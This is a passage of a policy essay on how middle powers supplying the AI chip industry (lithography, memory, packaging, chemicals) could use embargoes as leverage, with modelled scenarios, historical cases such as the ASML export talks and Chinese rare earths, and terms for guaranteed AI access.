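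Germany could therefore stop both new machines and repairs without any Dutch decision, even though German parts reach chipmakers through ASML. ASML depends so heavily on the German company Zeiss that it lends Zeiss money to expand. These loans stood at €1.9 billion at the end of 2025, up from €1.4 billion a year earlier, according to an analysis on longform.social, which concludes that Zeiss's capacity limits ASML's.

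The Netherlands depends on the United States. ASML owns Cymer, an American laser maker, and tested its next EUV light source at a research site in San Diego. ORF Middle East, a research institute, says that American components and intellectual property give Washington a "regulatory veto" over Dutch exports. Washington can use that veto to block a sale the Dutch government wants, but not to force ASML to deliver. It could retaliate against a refusal by cutting ASML off from American parts, but that would stop ASML's production for all its customers, including the chipmakers that supply American AI companies.

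### Memory

High-bandwidth memory works differently as a lever because every new AI processor needs its own set of stacks. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives rounded market shares for the second quarter of 2026 of 50 percent for SK Hynix, 33 percent for Samsung and 18 percent for the American company Micron. The two Korean companies therefore hold about 83 percent of the market. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15, so their combined share has risen slightly even though SK Hynix has lost ground to Samsung.

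The Korean government also benefits from a market with very little spare supply. In late 2025 an SK Hynix executive said the company had sold its entire 2026 capacity for HBM, ordinary working memory (DRAM) and flash storage, Notebookcheck reported. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* attributes the shortage to the building of data centres, which forecasters expected to account for 70 percent of memory demand in 2026. The largest cloud companies had signed long-term contracts that gave them priority, and other buyers paid for what remained. Memory prices rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter alone. By the second quarter the DRAM market was nearly five times its size a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research. Most of that increase must come from higher prices, since manufacturers can't build plants that fast.

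HBM prices moved differently from those of ordinary memory. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) describes a slight dip in 2026 and forecasts a sharp rise in 2027, as a new generation called HBM4 takes a larger share of sales. Supply is also growing, but CSIS reports that the general memory shortage is widely expected to last well into the 2030s.

Chip designers rarely disclose how much HBM they hold. The market is sold out, so they are unlikely to have built up large reserves, although those with long-term contracts may have set some aside. If a government threatened an embargo for months before imposing it, buyers would have a reason to hoard, but they could get only what memory makers had not already promised to other customers.

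South Korea also depends on American suppliers. Three companies hold 74 percent of the market for chip design software, by Akimitsu's count, and most of that software is American. Korean memory plants also use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, American companies that have to service the machines they sell. Washington could answer a memory embargo by withdrawing the companies' engineers from Korean plants. That would take months to reduce Korean output, and it would prolong the shortage Washington wanted to end.

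### Taiwanese chips and Japanese chemicals

The other inputs are brought together in Taiwan. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced processor manufacturing at 92 percent, though that figure is from 2021 and new plants elsewhere may since have reduced it. TSMC, the island's main chipmaker, performs about 90 percent of advanced packaging. A halt in Taiwan would stop the supply of finished AI chips within weeks, because the only buffer is chips that have already left the factory. It would also leave Korean memory unused, because nowhere else can take it in such quantities. But TSMC uses the same American software and tools as the Korean companies, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, so Taiwan is the least likely of these suppliers to try an embargo.

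Japan supplies materials that chipmaking uses up, including photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that a plant spreads on the silicon disc before each exposure. A chip with dozens of layers needs it dozens of times. JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo dominate the supply, according to ORF Middle East. Photoresist degrades in storage, which limits how much a plant can keep. Once the stock ran out, half-finished discs would wait at their next printing step and output would soon fall.

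If Japan withheld photoresist from everyone, plants in Taiwan and South Korea would be hurt first, as they would be under a general Dutch embargo. Japan could spare its neighbours by withholding it only from plants in the United States, but those plants make too few of the world's AI chips for this to have much effect. Withholding silicon discs could in principle be similarly powerful, since five companies make about 90 percent of them, but it would also hurt plants in Taiwan and South Korea first.

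### The same two years under different embargoes

To see how much these differences matter, suppose that a country has 100 units of AI compute and plans to add 100 in the first year and 150 in the second. That would give it a total of 350, ignoring old chips that go out of service.

If new lithography machines stop arriving and chip output stays at 100 in the second year, the fleet reaches 300, which is 14 percent less than planned. If the machines arrive on schedule but three quarters of the memory supply stops, stocks keep production on plan for three months, which yields 25 units. Production then falls to a quarter of the plan, yielding 18.75 of the planned 75 units in the other nine months and 37.5 of the planned 150 in the second year. The fleet ends at about 181, which is 48 percent less than planned.

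Market data can replace one of these assumptions, since they put South Korea's share of HBM supply at 83 percent. If South Korea withheld all of it, the fleet would end at about 163 units, 53 percent less than planned. For servicing, the table below uses the most pessimistic expert view, in which output falls steadily to zero over the first year. The table assumes planned output of 225 units in the third year. The last column expresses the loss at the end of year two as the number of months earlier that the original plan would have reached the same fleet size.

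| What stops | Fleet after year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 | Months behind plan after year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 350 | 575 | 0 |
| New lithography machines | 200 | 300 | 400 | 4 |
| Three quarters of memory | 144 | 181 | 238 | 14 |
| All Korean memory (83%) | 138 | 163 | 202 | 16 |
| All servicing, worst case | 150 | 150 | 150 | 18 |

The row for new machines probably overstates the harm because it attributes all the planned growth in the second year to them. Some of that growth would come from upgrades, better yields and production lines switched from phone chips to AI chips. If new machines contributed only 23 to 32 percent of the growth, as estimated above, the fleet would end 8 to 10 percent short of plan and two to three months late. The gap widens by the third year under either assumption, so an embargo on machines is better suited to a coalition that can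 wait.

Stocks of HBM are decisive only in a short embargo. If a government stopped memory exports for three months and the buyer had three months of stock, the only effect would be a rush to restock. Stocks matter less in a long embargo. Buyers with enough HBM for six months instead of three would end the second year with 184 units rather than 163.

Part of the loss is also reversible. Korean factories could keep making memory during the embargo, store it, and release it after a settlement. Buyers would then recover some of their missing chips, as fast as TSMC could package them. This helps the supplier negotiate, because it can offer to undo much of the damage.

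The fleet is a national total, however, and a government short of chips would not divide them evenly. Suppose that the leading AI laboratories normally buy a third of all new chips. If they had first claim on all the chips that Micron's 17 percent allowed, they would still receive about half of what they had planned to buy, while cloud customers, universities and smaller companies would get none. The laboratories could also shift existing chips from serving users to training new models, though they would lose revenue. An embargo that cuts the national fleet by half would therefore delay the most advanced models by less than the table suggests.

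### Replacing the machines

China is the only country known to be building a complete rival to ASML's EUV system. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had a prototype, which ORF Middle East says is not yet commercially viable. Chinese companies are far behind even in older technology, since domestic lithography machines meet only about 1 percent of the country's needs, according to CSIS.

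ASML's history gives a rough idea of how long the rest could take. It introduced its standard EUV platform in 2013, and eight years later customers were running about 100 of the machines, which were available for work between 75 and 95 percent of the time. A Chinese programme that moved at the same speed from its prototype would have a comparable fleet around 2034. It could go faster, because its engineers know that the method works and its government will pay for failures, or more slowly, because ASML had Zeiss and Trumpf as suppliers and China must replace them too.

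Even a working machine takes years to enter mass production. ASML shipped the first production-ready version of its High-NA machine, which prints finer features, in April 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel and Samsung plan to use such machines in mass production in 2028, and TSMC by 2030 or 2031. These chipmakers are experienced and trust ASML. A new supplier would have to persuade them to risk a plant worth tens of billions of dollars on an untested machine, unless an embargo left them no choice.

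The American start-up Substrate wants to print chips with X-rays, and another, xLight, wants to supply EUV machines with light from a particle accelerator. xLight's design would replace only the light source, so a chipmaker would still need the rest of ASML's machine and Zeiss's mirrors. Substrate's design would remove the need for the Dutch and German parts if it worked, but a plant would then need a new production process, with new masks and photoresist.

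ORF Middle East proposes that middle powers build a second source of EUV machines. Japan would supply materials, South Korea would provide a place to test the machines at scale, the United Arab Emirates would provide money, and India would provide engineers. This would reduce their dependence on one Dutch company, but it would also weaken the strongest chokepoint that any middle power holds. The proposal includes no maker of EUV optics, although the mirrors are among the hardest parts to copy.

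### Replacing the memory and the plants

Memory is easier to replace than lithography because a third supplier, Micron, already exists. If Korean exports stopped, Micron would have to raise its HBM output almost sixfold to fill the gap. It makes 24 percent of the world's DRAM, the memory chips stacked to make HBM, and could convert some of its production lines. Samsung more than doubled its share of the HBM market in a year, which suggests that an established memory maker can expand quickly once customers approve its product. But Samsung had a larger share of the DRAM market, at 38 percent, and Micron would also have to divert memory from phones and ordinary servers during a shortage.

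Micron is American, but it makes much of its DRAM in Japan and Taiwan, so its nationality is of limited help to Washington. CSIS calls the domestic US supply of memory "highly limited". A coalition that included Japan could ask Tokyo to restrict Micron's exports from Japan as well. Micron would resist, and the US government would treat the restriction as an attack on an American firm, but the Japanese plants and their workers are under Japanese law.

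Chinese memory is a more distant substitute. CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, raised its share of the world market from 4 to 10 percent in a year, but it depends heavily on ASML's equipment, so a Dutch service ban could hold it back too. The American government would also have to accept Chinese components in its most sensitive computers.

New plants in the United States will have to wait for machines. A company that has not yet ordered is now competing for deliveries in 2028 or later, and given the lag of more than a year reported by heise online, its first chips would come in 2029 or 2030. Projects already under way will be faster. Intel plans to start its next advanced process in 2028, and TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona. But most of the new capacity is going to South Korea and Taiwan, which together bought almost five times as much from ASML in the third quarter of 2026 as the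 United States did. One quarter can mislead, and the figures include older types of machine, but an American share of 13 percent does not suggest independence by the end of the decade.

### Are the replacements slower than AI?

The answer depends on the forecast of AI progress, and current forecasts span many years. *AI 2027* has AI systems overtake human researchers in 2027. *Europe 2031* places the American ultimatum over ASML in 2031. Someone who expects a plateau would add another decade or doubt that AI systems that capable will arrive at all. The table compares the rough timing of each embargo with an early date and a late one. The replacement times are estimates based on the lead times above and could be wrong by years.

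| What stops | Chip output falls after | Broad replacement | If decisive AI comes in 2028 | If it comes in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | More than a year | Mid-2030s | Too slow to matter | Large effect, though rivals may be close |
| EUV servicing | Months | Years for mirrors, less for labour | Strong effect | Depends on rival parts makers |
| Korean memory | Up to a few months | Around 2030 | Strong effect | Weak, if buyers start building early |
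| Taiwanese chips and packaging | Weeks | Early 2030s | Strongest effect | Weaker each year |

If AI progress is fast, replacement hardly matters, because nobody can build a memory industry in two years. An embargo would then have to reduce chip output in time, and only withholding memory, servicing or Taiwanese production would do that. If progress is slow, an embargo on new machines has time to work, but the United States and China also have time to build substitutes for everything else that could be withheld.

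A 16-month delay, as in the case of Korean memory, would be long for the industry, since Anthropic expected rivals to match its Mythos models within six to twelve months. But a Korean embargo would hit every American laboratory at once, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI might survive. The lead over Chinese laboratories is more vulnerable, because they already work with restricted supplies.

The number of chips is also an imperfect measure of AI progress. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has doubled about every six months, faster than the fleet grows in the example above. Developers can keep this up for a while by using more of their chips for a single training run, and better algorithms let them get more from each chip. An embargo therefore works best before AI systems start finding better algorithms themselves, but that is also when such a drastic step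 is hardest to argue for.

Suppliers would lose sales long after an embargo ended. CSIS argues that restrictions speed up a customer's efforts to do without the supplier, and cites China's December 2025 rule that chip plants must buy at least half of their equipment domestically. By then, China had been under export controls for years. If the United States lost Korean memory for even six months, its government would have the same reason to pay Micron to build plants in Idaho and New York, whatever the cost. South Korea could then expect to sell less to its largest customers for decades.

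## Has controlling a chokepoint worked before?

An embargo could set an AI leader back by months or years, but threatening one gives a supplier leverage only if the other government believes the threat and changes course in response. China achieved this with rare earths in 2025. Middle powers have a much weaker record. The Netherlands, which holds the strongest chokepoint among them, negotiated with Washington from 2022 to 2024 over ASML's exports to China and eventually adopted nearly all the limits Washington wanted.

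### How Washington got the Dutch to restrict ASML

The talks were about immersion machines, the most advanced that ASML makes apart from EUV. They print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. A plant can still make fairly advanced chips with them if it splits the pattern for one layer into several exposures. Each exposure has to line up with the one before, so the export rules sort the machines by overlay error, which is how far one pattern can land from its proper place over another.

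The United States had already stopped an earlier sale that it had no legal power to block. During Trump's first term, a Chinese customer was waiting for an EUV machine that contained too little American content for US law to apply. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X. The export licence lapsed and the machine never shipped.

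The next round began in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports to China of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and pressed its allies to do the same. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* (2026) reconstructs what followed, partly from interviews with former officials. In November the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said Washington could not simply impose such changes, because "the Americans need us too". President Biden raised the immersion machines with Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, concluded an unpublished deal with the Dutch, which Japan also joined. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding" because details remained open.

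The Dutch rules of June 2023 required a licence to export immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less, which covered ASML's three most advanced models. In September the government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping to China until January 2024, and Chinese customers hurried to buy. ASML reportedly shipped them 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

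American officials believed the Dutch had promised something else. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo raised the matter with ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink. The Dutch revoked licences for two of the models in January.

By then Washington had also claimed authority over ASML's older immersion machines. American export law can cover a foreign product in two ways, one of which depends on the product's American content. The usual de minimis rule exempts most foreign goods unless controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of their value. In October 2023 the Commerce Department cut that threshold to zero for machines with an overlay error between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, if they were going to plants that make advanced chips. A €50 million machine with €2 million of controlled American parts, or 4 percent of its value, would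 be exempt under the usual rule but covered under the zero threshold.

The other way, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how the product was made. It can cover a machine with no American parts if its maker used American technology or software. Press accounts often confuse the two rules. Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls* attributes American control of the older ASML machines to the foreign direct product rule, but the regulation ASML cited, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*, is a de minimis provision.

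In September 2024 the Dutch extended their own licence requirement to the same older machines, with the same overlay limits. The American claim no longer applied, so ASML could again seek licences from The Hague instead of Washington. Domino Theory interprets this as an attempt to keep as much autonomy as possible under pressure. That autonomy was narrow, since the Dutch recovered the right to issue licences by copying the American limits. In December 2024 Washington added two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, which covered ASML machines re-exported from a third country.

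### What the negotiators remember

*Challenges to Chokepoints* is by a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard who signs only as Dylan and previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute. He is very probably Dylan Rogers, the only person who fits in the Kennedy Memorial Trust's *Introducing our Kennedy Scholars for 2025-26*. His post previews a longer paper, for which he interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials who had worked on the negotiations. He chose ASML because it is the case in which a chokepoint is most likely to give a middle power leverage. If it failed to do so there, weaker chokepoints should do worse.

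Some of what he found looks like leverage. American officials described the October 2022 controls, which hurt US toolmakers such as Lam Research, as a down payment to persuade allies to join. Those controls also addressed an old Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese plants make up for their lack of EUV. ASML then sold a great many machines in the months between the deal and the Dutch rules. Even the zero de minimis rule helped the Dutch government, which could tell Beijing that Washington had left it no choice.

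Dylan thinks most of this is wrong. The US would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected this to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and Washington had the extra shipments stopped soon after learning of them. Several former US officials regretted only that they had not moved faster, and one called the foreign direct product rule a "pistol on the table". Bits&Chips (2023) wrote in March 2023 that Dutch resistance was futile because the US could use that rule.

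For a supplier coalition, the most important finding is why the Americans held back from using the rule earlier. Former officials mainly cited Biden's commitment to alliances, and some also worried that allies would design American components out of their products. None mentioned a risk that the Dutch would retaliate.

The dispute may have reached beyond chips. IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, a commentary from Bocconi University, claims that Washington brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations. Dylan's post includes no such account from his interviewees. If the claim is true, this would be a clear case of horizontal escalation, in which a state answers resistance in one field with pressure in another.

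The Dutch government did not fully control its own chokepoint either. Dylan's interviewees recall the government and ASML joining calls and negotiating with the Americans together, although Wennink said in January 2023 that ASML had no representatives at the government talks (Fortune, 2023). According to one US official, Wennink blamed the government when the Americans complained about the shipments. The extent of the sales had surprised ministers in The Hague, and a government that does not know how many machines a company is selling to China would struggle to ration them as part of a threat.

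These interviews are limited evidence. Dylan does not say how many people he interviewed, and all of them are anonymous. His tally includes any reason a transcript mentions at least once, so a passing remark counts as much as a main motive. Former officials also have reason to remember loyalty to allies more readily than fear of them. Dylan does not make clear whether he asked everyone directly about Dutch retaliation, which makes silence on the subject harder to interpret. Still, the officials were frank about other things, including their own mistakes, and they are unlikely to have all forgotten a serious fear of losing EUV machines.

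### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan concludes that a middle power has meaningful leverage only if it meets three conditions:

1. It controls an asset that the leading power cannot easily substitute.
2. Losing access to the asset would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation, in the same field or in others, for as long as it needs to.

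ASML easily meets the first. On Dylan's reading it fails the second, because stopping EUV deliveries would hurt the United States badly but might ruin ASML. The third is the hardest for the Dutch because of how ASML got its monopoly. American companies and laboratories did much of the early EUV research. ASML licensed that work from the US Department of Energy, then bought the leading American lithography company, Silicon Valley Group, in 2001. These steps shut out ASML's competitors, but they also left it with American patents, American factories and a parts supply that Washington can interrupt.

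The second condition should also account for how much each side cares about the dispute. Suppose an embargo would do 10 units of harm to the Netherlands and 8 to the United States. The Dutch have no leverage by Dylan's test. But if winning the dispute is worth 12 units to the Dutch and only 5 to the Americans, the Dutch would accept the embargo to win, and the Americans would give in to avoid it. A small state can therefore win even when the embargo hurts it more, if the issue is vital to it and minor to its opponent.

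In the immersion lithography dispute, by contrast, Washington regarded Chinese chipmaking as a matter of national security, while the Dutch stood to lose sales. ASML had a waiting list of about two years at the time, according to Fortune, so the Dutch had little reason to risk the whole company over those sales.

A coalition might make up for what one member lacks, but a chokepoint can make a coalition harder to form. In a student thesis at Leiden University, based partly on interviews with officials, van Veen proposes that ASML increases the Netherlands' own power but reduces its collective power, the strength a small state gets from acting with others.

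### Japan and South Korea, 2019

In 2019 Japan slowed deliveries of chip materials to South Korea, a fellow middle power, to put pressure on it. From 4 July it required a separate licence for each shipment of three materials: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans silicon) and fluorinated polyimide (a film used in displays). In August it also removed South Korea from its list of trusted export destinations. Japan cited lapses in South Korea's export controls. South Korea saw the restrictions as retaliation for an October 2018 ruling by its Supreme Court, which ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

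The controls stopped well short of an embargo. Japan approved a first shipment of photoresist in August, and Korean chip plants kept running throughout the dispute. The Korean government paid companies to develop substitutes, complained to the World Trade Organization and announced that it would leave a military intelligence agreement with Japan, though it suspended that decision at the last moment. Korean shoppers boycotted Japanese beer, clothes and cars.

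Japan's position was strong in photoresist, which Korean companies continued to buy mostly from Japan, but weak in hydrogen fluoride. Korean suppliers learned to make hydrogen fluoride pure enough, and Japanese exporters permanently lost much of that business. Restricting exports should have hurt South Korea more than Japan, because South Korea's largest export industry depended on a few chemicals worth little in themselves. But Japanese electronics companies needed Korean memory, so a complete halt in chemical exports would soon have hurt them too. Japan could withstand the Korean response, which cost brewers and carmakers money but did not threaten the state.

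South Korea did not change its position for almost four years. In March 2023 a new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, proposed to compensate the victims through a Korean foundation without requiring Japanese companies to pay. Japan lifted the controls on the three materials that month. Japan got roughly the settlement it wanted, but only after an election had brought in a president who wanted better relations with Japan anyway. There is little doubt that the controls themselves created a Korean hydrogen fluoride industry.

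### Chinese rare earths, 2025

Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and factory equipment, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Approvals came slowly, and within weeks carmakers were running out of magnets. Ford briefly idled a plant in Chicago.

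At first, Washington retaliated by restricting exports of chip design software, ethane and aircraft engine technology to China. It dropped those restrictions after talks in London in June led Beijing to promise faster licences. In a speech that month, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that China had "cornered the market". Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* quotes the speech as evidence that the United States is no longer the only power with chokepoints.

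In October China went further. It claimed authority over foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, and over some goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. It modeled these rules on the American zero de minimis rule and foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. When he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of the month, China agreed to suspend the October rules for a year. The United States lowered tariffs and suspended for a year a new rule that extended its export restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies.

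China met all three conditions. American companies had no other supplier of comparable size, Chinese exporters earned little from the metals compared with the damage caused by withholding them, and the Chinese economy could absorb a round of tariffs. Beijing also got an American concession on export controls, which Washington had usually kept out of trade bargaining. But its success will be hard to repeat. The US Defense Department bought a stake in the American producer MP Materials in July 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price, so that it can expand without fear of cheap Chinese competition.

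For a middle power, this case shows that the United States will bargain with a supplier that can hurt it, but it gives no indication that a smaller supplier could withstand the first round of American retaliation.

### Nexperia, 2025–26

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, and cars contain hundreds of them. The company is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, but a Chinese firm called Wingtech owns it, and a plant in Dongguan, China, packages most of its products. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government took power over the company's decisions because it feared that managers would move technology, money and production abroad. A day earlier, the United States had extended its export restrictions on blacklisted firms, which included Wingtech, to companies that those firms at least half owned. A Dutch court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive and placed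 Wingtech's voting rights under independent management.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers have to test and approve each replacement diode, so they couldn't easily switch to another supplier, and Honda soon halted a plant in Mexico. Nexperia also stopped sending European-made wafers to Dongguan. After talks, China let supplies resume, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November, about seven weeks after issuing it.

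Beijing's use of the chokepoint worked quickly but only in part. It held parts that were hard to replace at short notice, the shortage hurt European industry far more than it hurt China, and the Dutch had no comparable way to escalate that they were willing to use. But the minister could suspend only the ministerial order, so the court's measures remained and Wingtech did not get its votes back, as The Standard's *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026) reports.

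The dispute has since split the company in practice. Its Chinese units no longer take instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen and have been approving local wafer suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). Wingtech's sales fell by more than 90 percent in the first half of 2026. Wingtech rejected a proposal from court-appointed managers that would have left it with the Chinese business and only a minority stake in the rest. Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech, its parent company, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech responded that the order has no effect there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech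 to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

The Netherlands had ASML all along, but this did not deter China. One likely reason is that the Dutch had already stopped EUV exports and restricted the better immersion machines at American request. That left them with much less to bargain with, though they could still have threatened to stop servicing older machines in Chinese plants.

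| Case | What the user withheld | What the target did | Result | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and United States, 2022–24 | Nothing | Kept up the pressure | Dutch adopted American limits | First only |
| Japan and South Korea, 2019–23 | Licences for three materials | Built substitutes, boycotted, went to the WTO | Settlement after a change of president | First in part, second doubtful, third |
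| China and United States, 2025 | Rare earths and magnets | Retaliated, then negotiated | Mutual suspension of controls | All three |
| China and Netherlands, 2025–26 | Packaged Nexperia chips | Suspended its order | Supply resumed, ownership unresolved | All three for a short time |

### American pressure since 2025

The Trump administration has been more willing than Biden's to coerce allies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export bureau, has threatened to act alone if the Netherlands, Japan and others do not tighten their export controls, according to Bits&Chips' *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*. The main complaint is that ASML and Tokyo Electron may still service equipment in Chinese plants that make advanced chips, while American toolmakers may not. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) cites reports that Chinese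 manufacturers are upgrading old ASML machines to make 7-nanometre chips, and argues that the gap in controls harms Dutch security too.

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close this gap. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes a version that would give several departments 60 days to list the equipment and plants concerned, and Commerce 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with the allies. If the negotiations failed, the United States would extend its jurisdiction over the allies' tools. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that the present patchwork of controls helps Beijing and puts American companies at a disadvantage.

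A law would bind Washington as well as its allies. ChinaTalk points out that no later president could relax the controls alone. This makes the American threat more believable, because a Dutch prime minister could not talk the White House out of it. But it also leaves an ally with less to gain from bargaining, which is why the newsletter amuse on X opposes the bill. By its account, the House text even forbids officials to use a waiver to accept weaker allied rules. CSIS worries instead that a public deadline would make it difficult for the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their controls discreetly, as they have often done to limit Chinese retaliation.

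The MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the bill "extremely unwise" and sought support from France and the rest of the EU. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the parliament wrote to Congress in early December, saying the restrictions could undermine the technological advantage Washington wants to protect. These responses appeal to American self-interest and include no public threat to delay EUV machines.

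They have not stopped the bill. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders cleared it the same week for inclusion in the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The final text replaces an outright ban on allied companies servicing restricted machines with a requirement that they ask for American permission. That helps ASML a little, but it also moves the decision on whether Dutch engineers can service those machines in Chinese plants from The Hague to Washington.

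### Has anyone tested a threat?

Defenders of chokepoint strategies can reply that the Dutch case doesn't show that a threat would fail, because the Dutch never made one. This argument is somewhat persuasive. Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* observed that the American controls could not work without ASML, so the Dutch could have refused to cooperate without holding up any EUV shipments. American officials may have ignored the risk of retaliation only because a loyal ally had given them no reason to consider it. The worry that allies would design out American parts did restrain them somewhat, even without a threat.

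But the leverage Dylan describes is supposed to work without an open threat. If a supplier's power is real, the other side should take it into account before anyone mentions it, as American officials now do with Chinese rare earths. The Dutch had the most valuable machine in the industry, yet their negotiating counterparts found it hard to imagine the Dutch using it against them. They had good reason, because the Netherlands would have lost the exchange of retaliation that followed, and an open threat would not have changed that.

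Two other things could change it. The first is Dutch willingness to take risks. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues that the Dutch government accepted its losses in China because it assumed the United States was a reliable partner, and that American behaviour is now straining this assumption. The second is support from other countries. A country that faces retaliation alone might hold out if Germany, Japan and South Korea shared the burden. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* questions whether Europe can act as one even on export controls. None of the cases above involves several suppliers withholding something together.

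Using a chokepoint also has drawbacks when it works. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj warns that founders may avoid a country whose government might conscript their company into a trade war. The more familiar drawback is that customers start paying for substitutes, which happened in both the Korean and the rare-earth cases.

If the MATCH Act becomes law, the Dutch will have only months to comply, win a waiver or refuse. If they refused and slowed EUV deliveries, it would be the first direct test of a middle power's chokepoint against the United States. Even if that failed, it would not settle whether a chokepoint could secure access to AI, because the dispute is over a Chinese market that provides about 20 percent of ASML's revenue. A government might take risks to keep its hospitals and power grids supplied with AI that it would never take to protect those sales.

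## What could suppliers ask for in exchange for chips?

Governments of countries that supply the chip industry could ask for guaranteed access to the AI that the chips make possible. South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan would keep delivering memory, chemicals, machines and chips. In return, their ministries, armed forces and companies could keep using American frontier models even if Washington changed its mind. No government has publicly signed such a deal, although several have signed weaker ones.

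Suppliers that trade chips for access to models cannot take back the chips they have delivered, but a developer can withdraw an online model within minutes. Suppliers can therefore punish a breach only by stopping future deliveries. Suppose a year's supply is worth 10 units to the United States, and keeping its best models to itself would bring a one-time gain of 20. If it expects to need five more years of supply, it would lose 50 by breaking the deal. If it needs only one more year, it would lose 10, which is less than it would gain, so the threat would no longer deter it at the point when the models have become most valuable.

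### What a guarantee would have to cover

Suppliers would need both a contract with an AI company and a promise from the US government not to interrupt service except on agreed grounds. The contract alone would not be enough, because an export order like that of June 2026 would override it. A later president or Congress could still break the government's promise, but that would mean breaking an agreement with an ally, not just regulating a company.

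Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence, wants middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their militaries. Equal commercial terms are fairly easy to define as the same models on the same day at the same price, with an equal claim on capacity when compute is short. Comparable military access is harder to define because an ally may not know what the American armed forces use. A workable agreement might instead list tasks, such as defending military networks, and set a minimum standard for each.

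In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI. The exporter may gradually overcharge it, like a predatory software company. It may restrict supply to raise prices, as OPEC does with oil, or to free up compute for its own purposes. Or it may cut the country off, as Russia has done with gas. The table lists his remedies along with two further terms, a notice period and a local copy of the model.

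| Risk | What the buyer would see | Term to ask for | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | Higher prices or weaker versions | Freedom to change models within the same data centre | Software that works with several models |
| Squeezed supply | Slow service, tight usage limits | Reserved computing capacity | Providers in several countries, some domestic compute |
| Cut-off | No service | Notice period, local copy | Secure government data centres, an ally's weaker model |

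A local copy of a model would keep working if remote service were cut off, but only if the developer could not disable it from abroad. The US government would worry about the weights being stolen, and the buyer would want an export licence for them in advance. The copy would also become outdated. If rivals match a leading model within six to twelve months, as Anthropic has predicted, an old copy could keep a power grid's defences running through a dispute but could not keep an army level with its opponents for long.

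Notice matters because the two sides' threats take effect at different speeds. The June order took effect the same evening, whereas a Korean memory embargo would reduce chip output only after buyers had used up their stocks, perhaps three months later. With three months' notice, Seoul could stop deliveries immediately, and both sides' losses would begin at about the same time. Washington would want an exception for emergencies, such as a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, but a loosely worded exception would have permitted the June order.

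### How a buyer would notice a breach

A partial restriction of service is harder to prove than a complete cutoff, because exporters can blame constraints outside the contract. Leicht expects them to do this, as oil producers have done. To prove a restriction, a buyer would need figures on how long American customers wait and how much capacity they get.

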